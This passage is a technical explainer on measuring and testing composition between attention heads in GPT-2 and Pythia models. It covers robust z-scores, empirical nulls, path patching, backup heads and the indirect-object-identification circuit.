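Wang computed z for every pair of heads in seven open models and counted the pairs with z of at least 2 and the pairs with z of at most −2. The models were GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M (which has as many layers and heads as GPT-2 small), and the Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. If the heads were oriented at random, a little over 2% of the pairs would fall in each group.

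| Composition | GPT-2 small, above chance | GPT-2 small, below chance | Range over seven models, above | Range over seven models, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 55% (median z 16) | 34% (median z −8) | 40–84% | 4–39% |
| Q | 61% (median z 18) | 27% (median z −7) | 48–70% | 10–33% |
| V | 25% (median z 15) | 65% (median z −10) | 21–32% | 50–65% |

About a tenth of the head pairs in GPT-2 small have the scores expected from random orientation. Averaged over the three kinds of composition, between 70% and 89% of the pairs in each model are at least two standard deviations from chance. In a randomly initialised model of GPT-2's shape, 2% of pairs are above chance and 2% below for every kind of composition, and the figures for Pythia-160m before training are 3% and 2%. The baseline is therefore sound, and training produces the departures from it.

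These figures also settle the 2021 remark, at least for these models. Most pairs score below random matrices for V-composition, but in all seven models more pairs score above chance than below for Q- and K-composition.

Within each family, a smaller share of K- and Q-composition pairs score below chance in larger models. For K-composition, the share falls from 34% in the smallest GPT-2 to 23% in the largest, and from 27% to 4% in Pythia. But z-scores are a poor way to compare models, because wider heads average over more directions, so the same proportional departure from chance gives a larger z.

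### What a score below chance means

If a pair scores below chance, the writer's output directions are closer to perpendicular to the reader's directions than they would be in a random arrangement. Wang calls such pairs avoidant, but the reader can still respond strongly to the writer. In GPT-2 small, the median z for K-composition pairs below chance is −8, which corresponds to a score of about 0.032 if we use the spread of the pair 4.7 and 8.10. At that score, on inputs spread evenly over all directions, the reader would respond almost 90% as strongly as it would to a randomly oriented writer with the same gains.

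In GPT-2 small, with the three kinds of composition pooled, the pairs that score above chance mostly join a head in layers 2 to 6 to a head one to three layers later. Pairs within layers 7 to 11 mostly score below chance. Heads in layer 0 also score below chance with heads in layers 1 to 7, but they align strongly with the heads of layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding matrix.

For V-composition, at least half of all pairs score below chance in every model. Wang describes this as active suppression but leaves the reason open, and there is no agreed explanation. Training might steer heads' values away from what earlier heads write because moving the same information twice does harm. The low scores might also arise for unrelated reasons, for example if most values read directions that the token embeddings use while most heads write along other directions. Counting scores can't distinguish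 these explanations. The low scores do fit the finding that virtual heads had little effect on the loss in the 2021 two-layer model, although a low average is little evidence about the few highest-scoring pairs.

### Why the random baseline can't select connections

If we list the connections in GPT-2 small by keeping every pair with a z of at least 2, an average of 47% of pairs pass across the three kinds of composition. That is about 13,400 of the 28,512 candidates (9,504 pairs of heads times three kinds of composition). A list that includes nearly half of all candidates is useless for finding circuits.

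Raising the threshold a little wouldn't help, because the median above-chance pair has a z between 15 and 18. The pair with a z of 15.7 is typical of above-chance pairs.

Random orientation is the wrong baseline because trained heads share structure for many reasons other than one head depending on another. Elhage and colleagues observed that token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, and Wang found that the heads of every layer in GPT-2 small read the embedding matrix above chance. If one head writes information about token identity and a hundred later heads read token identity, all hundred pairs will score above chance, whether or not any of the later heads depends on that particular writer.

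A high z therefore shows that training has shaped the relative orientation of the two heads. Training does this to nearly every pair, so a high z doesn't distinguish one pair from the rest.

### Comparing trained pairs with each other

The alternative is to compare each trained pair with other trained pairs. Statisticians developed this approach for genetic studies that test thousands of genes at once. They estimate the distribution of unremarkable results, called the empirical null distribution, from the data instead of deriving it from theory. Wang applies this approach to head pairs in four steps.

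1. Sort the candidates into groups by kind of composition and by the number of layers between writer and reader. In GPT-2 small there are 3 kinds and 11 distances, so 33 groups. The distance matters because nearby heads share more structure than distant ones, and a score that is typical at one distance may be exceptional at another.
2. In each group, find the median score and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The robust z-score of a pair is then (C − median) / (1.4826 × MAD). The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution.
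3. Convert each robust z-score into a p-value, the probability that a draw from a normal distribution would be at least as high.
4. For each kind of composition, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the selected pairs to 5%.

The median and the MAD keep an exceptional pair from distorting the baseline and spread it is measured against. Take a group of seven scores, 0.030, 0.034, 0.036, 0.038, 0.040, 0.044 and 0.120. The median is 0.038 and the MAD is 0.004, so the last pair has a robust z of 13.8. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the 0.120 would raise both, and the pair's z would drop to 2.2. When Wang used the mean and standard deviation on GPT-2 small, the estimated spread grew by up to a factor of five in some groups, and 61% of the selected connections disappeared.

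Step 4 is necessary because we test so many pairs. If we kept every pair with a p-value below 0.05, about 475 of the 9,504 pairs for each kind of composition would pass even if none were exceptional. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the k smallest. The cutoff is stricter when fewer pairs stand out. In GPT-2 small, it is a robust z between 2.8 and 3.2, depending on the kind of composition.

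This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%. They connect only 717 pairs of heads, because 326 pairs pass for more than one kind of composition. The selection barely changes if we measure the spread with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) instead of the MAD. 987 candidates then pass, and all but one of them are among the 1,051. In each of Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, about 115,000 of 1.5 million candidates pass, or 7.6%.

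The share of linked pairs rises with distance, from 6.4% for heads in adjacent layers to 13.9% for heads ten layers apart. The method compares each pair only with others at the same distance, so the rise means that a larger share of distant pairs stand out from their group. It doesn't mean that distant pairs have higher scores in general.

The same method can also find pairs that score exceptionally low for their group. GPT-2 small has only 28 pairs as far below the median as the selected pairs are above it, while the two larger Pythia models have 5,229 and 4,179. Almost all of these are V-composition pairs. Below-chance V-composition in GPT-2 small is therefore mostly spread across the whole population of pairs, with few extreme cases.

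### What the 5% does and doesn't cover

A false positive in this procedure is a pair from the ordinary part of its group that happened to score high. The calculation uses no text, so the 5% limit doesn't mean that 95% of the selected pairs exchange information when the model runs. The limit is also approximate, because the procedure relies on the normal curve far out in its tail, where a small error in shape matters a great deal. Each head also belongs to 132 of the pairs, so the scores aren't independent.

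The method also assumes that real connections are rare in each group. If most pairs in a group were connected, the median would be the score of a connected pair, and few connected pairs would stand out. Nearly every head reads the embeddings, so Wang reports the strength of every connection between a head and the embedding matrix instead of selecting some. The same problem could occur on a smaller scale between heads, where a connection that doesn't pass may still be real but only as strong as most others in its group.

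### The Projection Kernel's random reference

The Projection Kernel, which ignores the gains, has a similar baseline. Around its mean for random subspaces of width m, which is about 5.3 out of 64 in GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximate normal distribution with

variance = 2m²(d − m)² / (d²(d − 1)(d + 2))

In GPT-2 small the standard deviation is about 0.11. Wang's formula gives the same variance for two heads with 64 equal gains, once we multiply C² by m² to convert it to the Projection Kernel.

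The spread is again narrow, so a Projection Kernel of 6 is more than six standard deviations above chance even though it exceeds the random value by less than one dimension out of 64.

Yamagiwa and colleagues mainly use the random distribution to compare types of matrix pairing. One head's query, key, value or output matrix can be paired with another's in 16 ways, and for each they measured how far the distribution of scores in GPT-2 small departs from the random one. The departure was large for the three pairings that composition uses, which match an output matrix with a later head's query, key or value matrix. It was also large for two matrices of the same type and for queries with keys. Scores were close to random for pairings that correspond to no step in the model's computation, such as an earlier head's values with a later head's outputs. This is good evidence that the scores as a whole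 carry information about how heads connect.

They warn against using the same distribution to test significance. Even the pairing closest to random had a noticeably different spread from the theoretical distribution, so a small p-value might only reflect that mismatch. They recommend a baseline built from the observed weights, which Wang's groups provide for the composition score.

### A rule for reading a score

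Multiplying the squared score by d gives its ratio to the value expected by chance. For a score of 0.05 in GPT-2 small, this is 0.0025 × 768 = 1.9, nearly twice what random orientation would give. A ratio near 1 provides no evidence of a connection, and a ratio well below 1 means that the heads' directions overlap less than random ones would. The z-score shows whether a departure from 1 could be due to random orientation, but we can conclude little about an individual pair in a trained model from its passing that test.

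A composition score is best compared with the scores of other pairs of the same kind, at the same layer distance, in the same model, and computed from weights with the same preprocessing. The table shows a score of 0.05 in two invented groups of pairs.

| Group | Median | 1.4826 × MAD | Robust z for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.036 | 0.003 | 4.7 |
| second | 0.040 | 0.005 | 2.0 |

Someone searching every pair in GPT-2 small should look for a robust z of about 3 or more. The pair would be a candidate connection in the first group and unremarkable in the second. Larger models need a new cutoff from the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because the number of candidates and the share that stand out are both different.

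The threshold can be lower for a single pair that we chose in advance for reasons other than its score, such as a previous-token head and an induction head that we identified from their attention patterns. We are running only one test, so a robust z of about 1.6 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05.

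## How do interventions show that one head uses another's output?

A high composition score makes a pair of heads a candidate for composition, but the score is computed without running the model on any text. To test whether the reader head depends on the writer head when the model runs, researchers change what the writer adds to the residual stream and record the effect on the reader and on the model's answer.

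### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many texts. If ablating the writer and the reader separately makes the model worse at a task each time, its performance depends on both heads. This doesn't show that the reader uses the writer's output, because the two heads could contribute to the answer independently.

A more direct test is to ablate the writer and record the reader's attention pattern. If the pattern changes, the reader depends on the writer, but possibly through a third head or an MLP layer. The pattern also doesn't show whether the effect entered through the reader's queries or its keys. The ablation of previous-token heads in Pythia 1B revealed even less about the route, since it measured only the accuracy of the final prediction.

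Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output that the same component produced on another prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of prompts to study GPT-2 small on the IOI task, now the usual test case for these methods. The clean prompt was a sentence like the one about Mary and John. The altered prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. Patching a head's output from the altered prompt into the clean run therefore removes what the head wrote about the original names and their repetition, and leaves most of the rest in place.

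### One query edge, step by step

Path patching replaces the earlier head's output only along a chosen route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) credits Wang and colleagues with the original version, which measured one head's effect on the queries, keys or values of later heads, and extends it to any set of routes from input to output. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of how language models handle different languages, describes path patching as the most widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability.

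To test whether a writer affects a reader through the reader's queries, we can proceed as follows.

1. Run the altered prompt and save the writer's output Δ′_i at each position i.
2. Run the clean prompt. Save the writer's output Δ_i, the stream vector x_i that the reader receives, and the reader's attention pattern.
3. Compute the query that the reader would have had if only the writer's output had been different, q′_i = W_Q (x_i − Δ_i + Δ′_i). (This leaves out layer normalization.)
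4. Run the clean prompt again with q′_i in place of the reader's query at the destination. Keep the reader's keys and values clean, and let every later layer run normally.
5. Compare the reader's attention pattern and the answer's logit with those from step 2.

If the reader's attention pattern shifts, its queries respond to something that differs between the writer's two outputs. If the answer's logit also falls, the model relied on that information for this prompt. Both measurements are necessary, because attention can shift without changing the answer, and a lower logit doesn't show where the attention went.

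To test a key edge, we put the altered output into the keys at the source positions. We normally patch all sources at once, since the softmax compares them with one another. To test a value edge, we put the altered output into the values at the source positions. This can't change the attention pattern, so we look at the logit and at the reader's output, which changes by Σ_j A_ij W_OV (Δ′_j − Δ_j).

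In the earlier example with two sources, the writer adds to the stream at the destination and at source j. Suppose it adds nothing on the altered prompt. Patching the query edge then lowers the weight on source j from 0.9997 to 0.88, and patching the key edge lowers it to 0.50. Patching both also gives 0.50, so the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reversed the test by listing the routes that should matter, running a different text through all the others, and measuring how much the loss on each token changed. Their model had the same layout as the one in the causal scrubbing experiments, with previous-token head 0.0 and induction heads 1.5 and 1.6. In the table, 100% means the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% means the hypothesis does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

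| Input to the induction heads | Simple account | Also allowing all first-layer heads to read the same token |
|---|---|---|
| values, from the source token | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| queries, from the current token | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| keys, from the token before the source | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| all three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The gains for queries and values fit the earlier finding that first-layer heads write a second version of the current token. The gain for keys was small, and giving the queries and keys three tokens of context raised the total only to 55.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at the tokens on which the patched model still did worse. They concluded that head 1.5 also copies earlier tokens that tend to recur, such as "Newport" in an article about a musician, whether or not the current token matches anything. Accounting for this copying brought the total to 73.5%.

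### Choices that change the result

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Replacing the output with its mean keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies from text to text. They averaged over altered prompts from the same template so that the mean still contained information about the prompts' grammar.

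Patching from a single altered prompt is a narrower test, because it removes only the information that differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the words "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, which the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered this rate to 82.5%, and doing the same for head 6.1 lowered it to 83.9%. Replacing either head's output with its output for a different number left the rate at about 88%. They tentatively suggest that these heads help the model recognise that the token is a number, which is true in both prompts.

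The choice of altered prompt can hide a head's effect. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their effect on the IOI task. Induction head 5.5 came second when the altered prompt had three unrelated names, but fell out of the top 26 when they only swapped the two names. A prompt with swapped names still repeats a name, so a head that detects the repetition has much the same output on both prompts.

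Researchers also have to decide which components between the writer and the reader may respond to the change. Wang and colleagues held the heads in between at their clean outputs but let the MLP layers recompute, so their "direct" effect includes routes through MLP layers, which compute something new from the writer's output. The procedure above holds everything in between fixed, which matches the route the composition scores describe. If we let the heads recompute as well, the result includes every indirect route through a third head.

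Experimenters also have to choose an output measure. Wang and colleagues use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one and averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. A head that raises both logits equally does not change this difference. It changes the probability of the right name, but that probability also depends on every other token in the vocabulary. The KL divergence between the output distributions before and after patching is positive for any change, so it does not show the direction. For example, patching heads 9.9 and 10.7 along their direct routes to the logits has opposite effects on the logit difference, but the KL divergence would be positive for both.

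Average loss can also hide errors, because patching may raise the loss on some tokens and lower it on others. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore take the absolute change on each token before averaging. This may partly explain why the simple account of induction scores 28% in their test and 35% under causal scrubbing, which compared average losses, though the two experiments also cover different tokens.

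### Interaction effects

Patching works in two directions. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but inserts a component's output from the altered prompt, and denoising does the reverse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the two measure different quantities, which they define using terms from the statistics of causal mediation. Let Y(r, m) be the output measure when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and the component's output comes from prompt m.

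- The natural indirect effect is what noising measures: NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, altered).
- The pure indirect effect is what denoising measures: PIE = Y(altered, clean) − Y(altered, altered).
- The interaction is the difference: INT = NIE − PIE.

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For example, suppose two heads each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, and we patch one of them.

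| How the answer depends on the two heads | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is their sum | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| either head is enough (their maximum) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| it needs both (their product) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same arithmetic applies to edges. In the example above, noising the query edge lowers the score of source j from 10 to 2.5, an effect of 7.5. Denoising it raises the score from 0.5 to 2, an effect of 1.5. The difference between the two effects is the interaction, 6, which equals the both-sides term from the expansion of the attention score.

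Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these quantities in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. For head 9.9, a name-mover head, which copies a name to the output, inserting its clean output into the altered run raises the logit difference by 2.575 (its PIE). Taking that output away from the clean run lowers it by only 0.294 (its NIE), so the head's INT is −2.281. The head ranks first among the 144 heads by PIE but 12th by NIE, because the PIE measures what the head can do without help, while the NIE measures what the model loses without the head.

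Heads that work through later heads show the opposite pattern. Induction head 5.5 has an NIE of 1.082 and a PIE of 0.020. Its output is useful only if later heads act on it, and the altered prompt doesn't contain the right name for them to copy. Denoising one head at a time would therefore miss most of the writer heads in this circuit.

The size of the interaction depends on how much the two prompts differ and how nonlinear the later layers are between them. If the prompts differ in one word, noising and denoising can rank the heads almost identically. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation was 0.996. On IOI, it was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

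Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of two heads as the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. It is positive if the heads can replace each other. If one head matters only because a second head reads its output, the cross-interaction is negative, because ablating the second head already removes the first head's effect. Ablating head 8.6, an S-inhibition head that steers name movers away from the repeated name, lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and ablating induction head 5.5 lowers it by 1.08. Ablating both lowers it by 1.79 instead of about 2.3, so their cross-interaction is negative.

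All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that helps detect the repetition have a negative cross-interaction. Composition would produce this sign, but so would two heads that never read each other's output if a third head depended on both. The cross-interaction also doesn't show whether a signal enters through queries, keys or values, so it can suggest an edge to test with path patching but can't replace that test.

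Interactions among many heads can make ablation results look paradoxical. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output only after the regular name-mover heads have been knocked out. They called these backup name-mover heads, and researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Because of self-repair, testing one head at a time makes both kinds of head look less important than they are. The backups compensate when a regular head is removed, and they do little while the regular heads are intact.

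A set of routes can pass a path-patching test and still omit many that the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority fully accounts for the outcome. For the same reason, a small effect from patching one edge between heads isn't evidence that the edge is missing. If another head supplies the reading head with the same information, we have to patch both writing heads to see the dependence.

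Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a search for backups.

1. Choose a set of primary heads. For the IOI task, they took the three name movers.
2. With the primary heads in place, zero each of the other 141 heads in turn and measure how much the output changes.
3. Zero the primary heads, then zero each of the other heads in addition and measure the further change.
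4. Rank the heads by how much their effect grew from step 2 to step 3.

The method measures the size of a change as the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities, so it needs no correct answer. This matters for backup heads because less than 1% of each one's effect, measured this way, lay along the direction that separates the right name from the repeated one.

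Their measurements show how much one-at-a-time tests miss. Before any ablation, the logit difference was 2.57 on their prompts.

| Heads zeroed | Sum of their separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The search ranked a documented backup head above another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time. The best of the standard attribution methods, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model, did so 66.5% of the time. When Gong and colleagues repeated the search with 16 other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage as the name movers when ablated, the figure fell to about 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are ablated, not just on how much damage the ablation does. Replacing the ablated heads' outputs with means instead of zeros gave 97.4%, and replacing them with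 values from other prompts gave 96.1%.

To check that these heads compensate, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and fixed the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads at their values from the intact run, so that these heads couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. It fell by 0.57 when they fixed the eight documented backups instead, and by 0.27 (standard deviation 0.37) when they fixed eight random heads.

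The evidence that the search works more generally is weaker. Only four of the eight documented backups were among the search's top eight heads. The search also has to be given the primary heads, and the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the only one with documented backups. In twelve other tests, covering four types of primary head and three prompt formats, Gong and colleagues compared the search's ranking with how much each head compensated, which they measured by holding that head fixed. The average rank correlation was only 0.12. A much simpler method, which looks for heads whose output size rises and falls with that of the name movers, did nearly as well on the documented backups, at 93%, without removing anything. However, removing the heads it picked reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups less closely.

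Which heads count as backups also depends on the choices described earlier. Wang and colleagues found that four of their eight backups behave much like name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced outputs with those from an altered prompt and measured the logit difference, three of these four (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Head 10.2, which isn't one of the four, behaved like a backup, and its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed.

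## How do heads signal to name-mover heads through their queries?

The most closely studied example of Q-composition comes from the IOI task, where heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 small change the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output. In the usual induction circuit, by contrast, an earlier head's output enters a later head's keys. Wang and colleagues traced the IOI route by starting at the logits and working backwards, one group of heads at a time. Their 26-head circuit uses all three kinds of composition, and Q-composition is the last step before the answer.

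### One sentence, token by token

On sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time and gives the right name an average probability of 49%. The circuit roughly follows a simple rule that solves the task: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

1. At "went", the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the first "John" and add a record of it to the stream.
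2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John".
3. At the same position, the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", because their keys pick up the record from step 1. Like the duplicate-token heads, they write something that depends on where the first "John" stands.
4. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and bring what they find there to the end of the sentence.
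5. The name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 also work at "to". Their queries now contain the output of the S-inhibition heads. They attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit.

The induction heads help here by signaling that "John" is repeated. Their usual behavior, copying the token after the first "John", would make the model predict "went", which is useless.

The last step has to go through the queries because no position can use later tokens. The keys at "Mary" and the first "John" depend only on the words up to those positions, so they are the same whether or not "John" appears again. Only the second "John" and later positions can hold information about the repetition. When a name mover compares "Mary" with the first "John", the information about which name is repeated can therefore come only from its query at "to".

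In the four-term split of the attention score, the S-inhibition heads contribute Δ_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where Δ_i is their output at "to" and x_j is the residual stream at source position j. Δ_i is the same for every source, but the contribution differs because each x_j contains different name and position information. The table shows invented scores, already divided by the square root of the head width. One part of the S-inhibition output matches the name "John", and another matches the position of the first "John".

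| Source | Score without S-inhibition | Change from the name | Change from the place | Final score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| first "John" | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| second "John" | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| start of text | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The score of "Mary" never changes. Its weight rises because the softmax hands on the weight that the two Johns lose.

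### The evidence from path patching

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the logits, using its output from the prompts with three unrelated names. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The first three are the name movers. The more they attend to a name, the more they write along that name's unembedding direction (the correlation is above 0.81). To test whether they copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the stream vector at a name by each head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

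Next, they patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. The four S-inhibition heads had the largest effects. Patching all four paths together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", which is the change Q-composition should produce.

Knockout experiments show that the circuit depends heavily on these four heads. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with mean outputs, the circuit still reached a logit difference of about 3.1, or 87% of the full model's. Without the S-inhibition heads, it reached only 0.24. Adding back one of the four raised it to between 0.43 (for 7.3) and 1.01 (for 8.10). The four individual gains add up to 2.26, but adding back all four at once gives a gain of about 2.9, so the heads reinforce each other a little.

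The account also predicts that repeating the right name will confuse the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, the model preferred the wrong name 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the increase.

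This account has gaps. A search found parts of the circuit whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also excludes the MLP layers, which the researchers left running. Knocking out the first MLP layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, and so does knocking out all the later ones together. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

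### Which name, and which place

The two changes in the invented table correspond to two signals that Wang and colleagues found in the S-inhibition heads' output. The token signal encodes the identity of the repeated name and reduces the name movers' attention to every occurrence of it. The position signal encodes where that name first occurs and reduces their attention to that position, whatever name is there.

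In an ordinary prompt, the two signals always point to the same name. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on altered prompts, saved the S-inhibition heads' output, and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. They recomputed everything after these heads, because the later name movers, backup heads and negative heads influence each other.

| Altered prompt | Token signal | Position signal |
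|---|---|---|
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | unrelated name | original |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | original | inverted |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | inverted | inverted |

Combining these changes gives all six cases. The next table shows the logit difference in each.

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
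|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal flips the answer in every row, even when the token signal is correct. Inverting only the token signal halves the logit difference but leaves the right name ahead. Wang and colleagues approximate the six logit differences as 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token, where a signal counts as 1 if original and −1 if inverted, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The average error is about 7% of the baseline.

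All six measured values exceed this formula's predictions by 0.14 to 0.45. Adding a constant of about 0.28 would remove most of the error, so the two signals combine almost additively. The constant reflects a small bias towards the correct name that neither signal explains. The additivity is a little surprising, because the signals act on attention scores and the softmax doesn't preserve sums. It holds for the logit difference averaged over many prompts, and may not hold for each prompt.

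The position signal isn't an absolute position, since lengthening the start of the sentence, which moves both Johns by the same amount, barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56). Wang and colleagues expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two mentions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proposes a simpler signal, based on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after "and". The evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split activations into a few recognisable features. The important features in layer 5 distinguished repeated names in this way.

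The same study tested the idea by patching in the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from prompts that shared little with the originals except this before-or-after relation. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting these outputs to zero, so an exact distance can't be essential to the signal. The signal may even be a single yes-or-no fact, since the test sentences always name two people joined by "and".

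*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, later tested how well methods can locate each of the two signals among the four S-inhibition heads.

### What the S-inhibition heads read

In the original measurements, Wang and colleagues patched earlier heads into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values separately. Later papers don't all describe this middle part of the circuit in the same way.

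- Through the values at the second "John", four heads had a significant effect: the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. This was the strongest of the three routes.
- Through the keys, heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 helped, while 0.1 and 3.0 had the opposite effect to the one they have through the values.
- Through the queries, no head had a significant effect.

The main link is therefore V-composition. An S-inhibition head doesn't need to attend to the first "John", because it attends to the second and reads the information other heads have written there about the first. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads that help through the keys strengthen the position signal, presumably by making the second "John" easier to attend to.

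The S-inhibition heads get the position signal, but not the token signal, from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in these earlier heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When the replacement outputs came from prompts with a different repeated name in the same place, the drop was less than 8% as large.

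The S-inhibition heads can probably get the name "John" without any earlier head, because they attend to the second "John", where the stream contains its embedding. Chen and colleagues traced a route from the repeated name's embedding through the first MLP layer into the values of head 8.6, which fits this explanation.

*Talking Heads* describes the link from duplicate-token to inhibition heads as value composition, in agreement with the original. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) has the duplicate-token heads pass on both the position and the identity of the repeated name. They may well write both, but the 8% figure shows that the S-inhibition heads make little use of the identity. A more serious slip appears in an answer by GPT-5 that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces. In that answer the S-inhibition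 heads suppress the repeated name's logit at the final position. Their main effect is on where the name movers attend. (They do have some direct effect on the logits, which became visible when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers.)

Chen and colleagues checked each link without patching. On 100 IOI prompts, they started from the receiving heads and ranked all earlier heads, except those in layer 0, by how much credit their method gave each one through a given input to the receiving head.

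| Receiving heads and input | Expected senders | Median rank | Share of cases in which the method found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| name movers, queries | S-inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| name movers, keys | S-inhibition heads | 10 | 48% |
| S-inhibition heads, values | duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition heads, values | induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| induction heads, keys | previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

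The first two rows are the most useful because they show the same heads in the same sentences ranking first on one input and far down on the other. The evidence for the duplicate-token heads is weaker than it looks. Two of the three heads with that label are in layer 0, which Chen and colleagues left out because layer-0 components received high credit on every prompt, including prompts with no repeated name. The 95% is therefore based on head 3.0 alone. The label on head 0.10 is also in doubt. Wang and colleagues called that head fuzzy, and when Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the head classification, head 0.5 had the highest duplicate-token score and replaced it.

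### A head that lowers the logits of expected words

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" as name movers do, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. Lowering the right answer's logit is hard to explain from this task alone. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text.

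Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

1. Earlier components copy a word from the context and predict "love" again.
2. At "and", head 10.7 forms a query from this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", and "war" gains.

The queries encode the model's current prediction, and the keys encode which token is at each source position. McDougall and colleagues tested this using the model's weights. They used each token's unembedding vector, the direction a component writes in to predict that token, as the query input. They used each token's representation after the first MLP layer as the key input. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the query for a token gave that same token the highest attention score.

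A head that matched identical tokens could produce the same result, since GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. But the match was much weaker when the researchers built the query from a token's identity instead of the prediction, which argues against that explanation. The OV matrix does what step 3 requires. For 84.70% of tokens, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that fall most.

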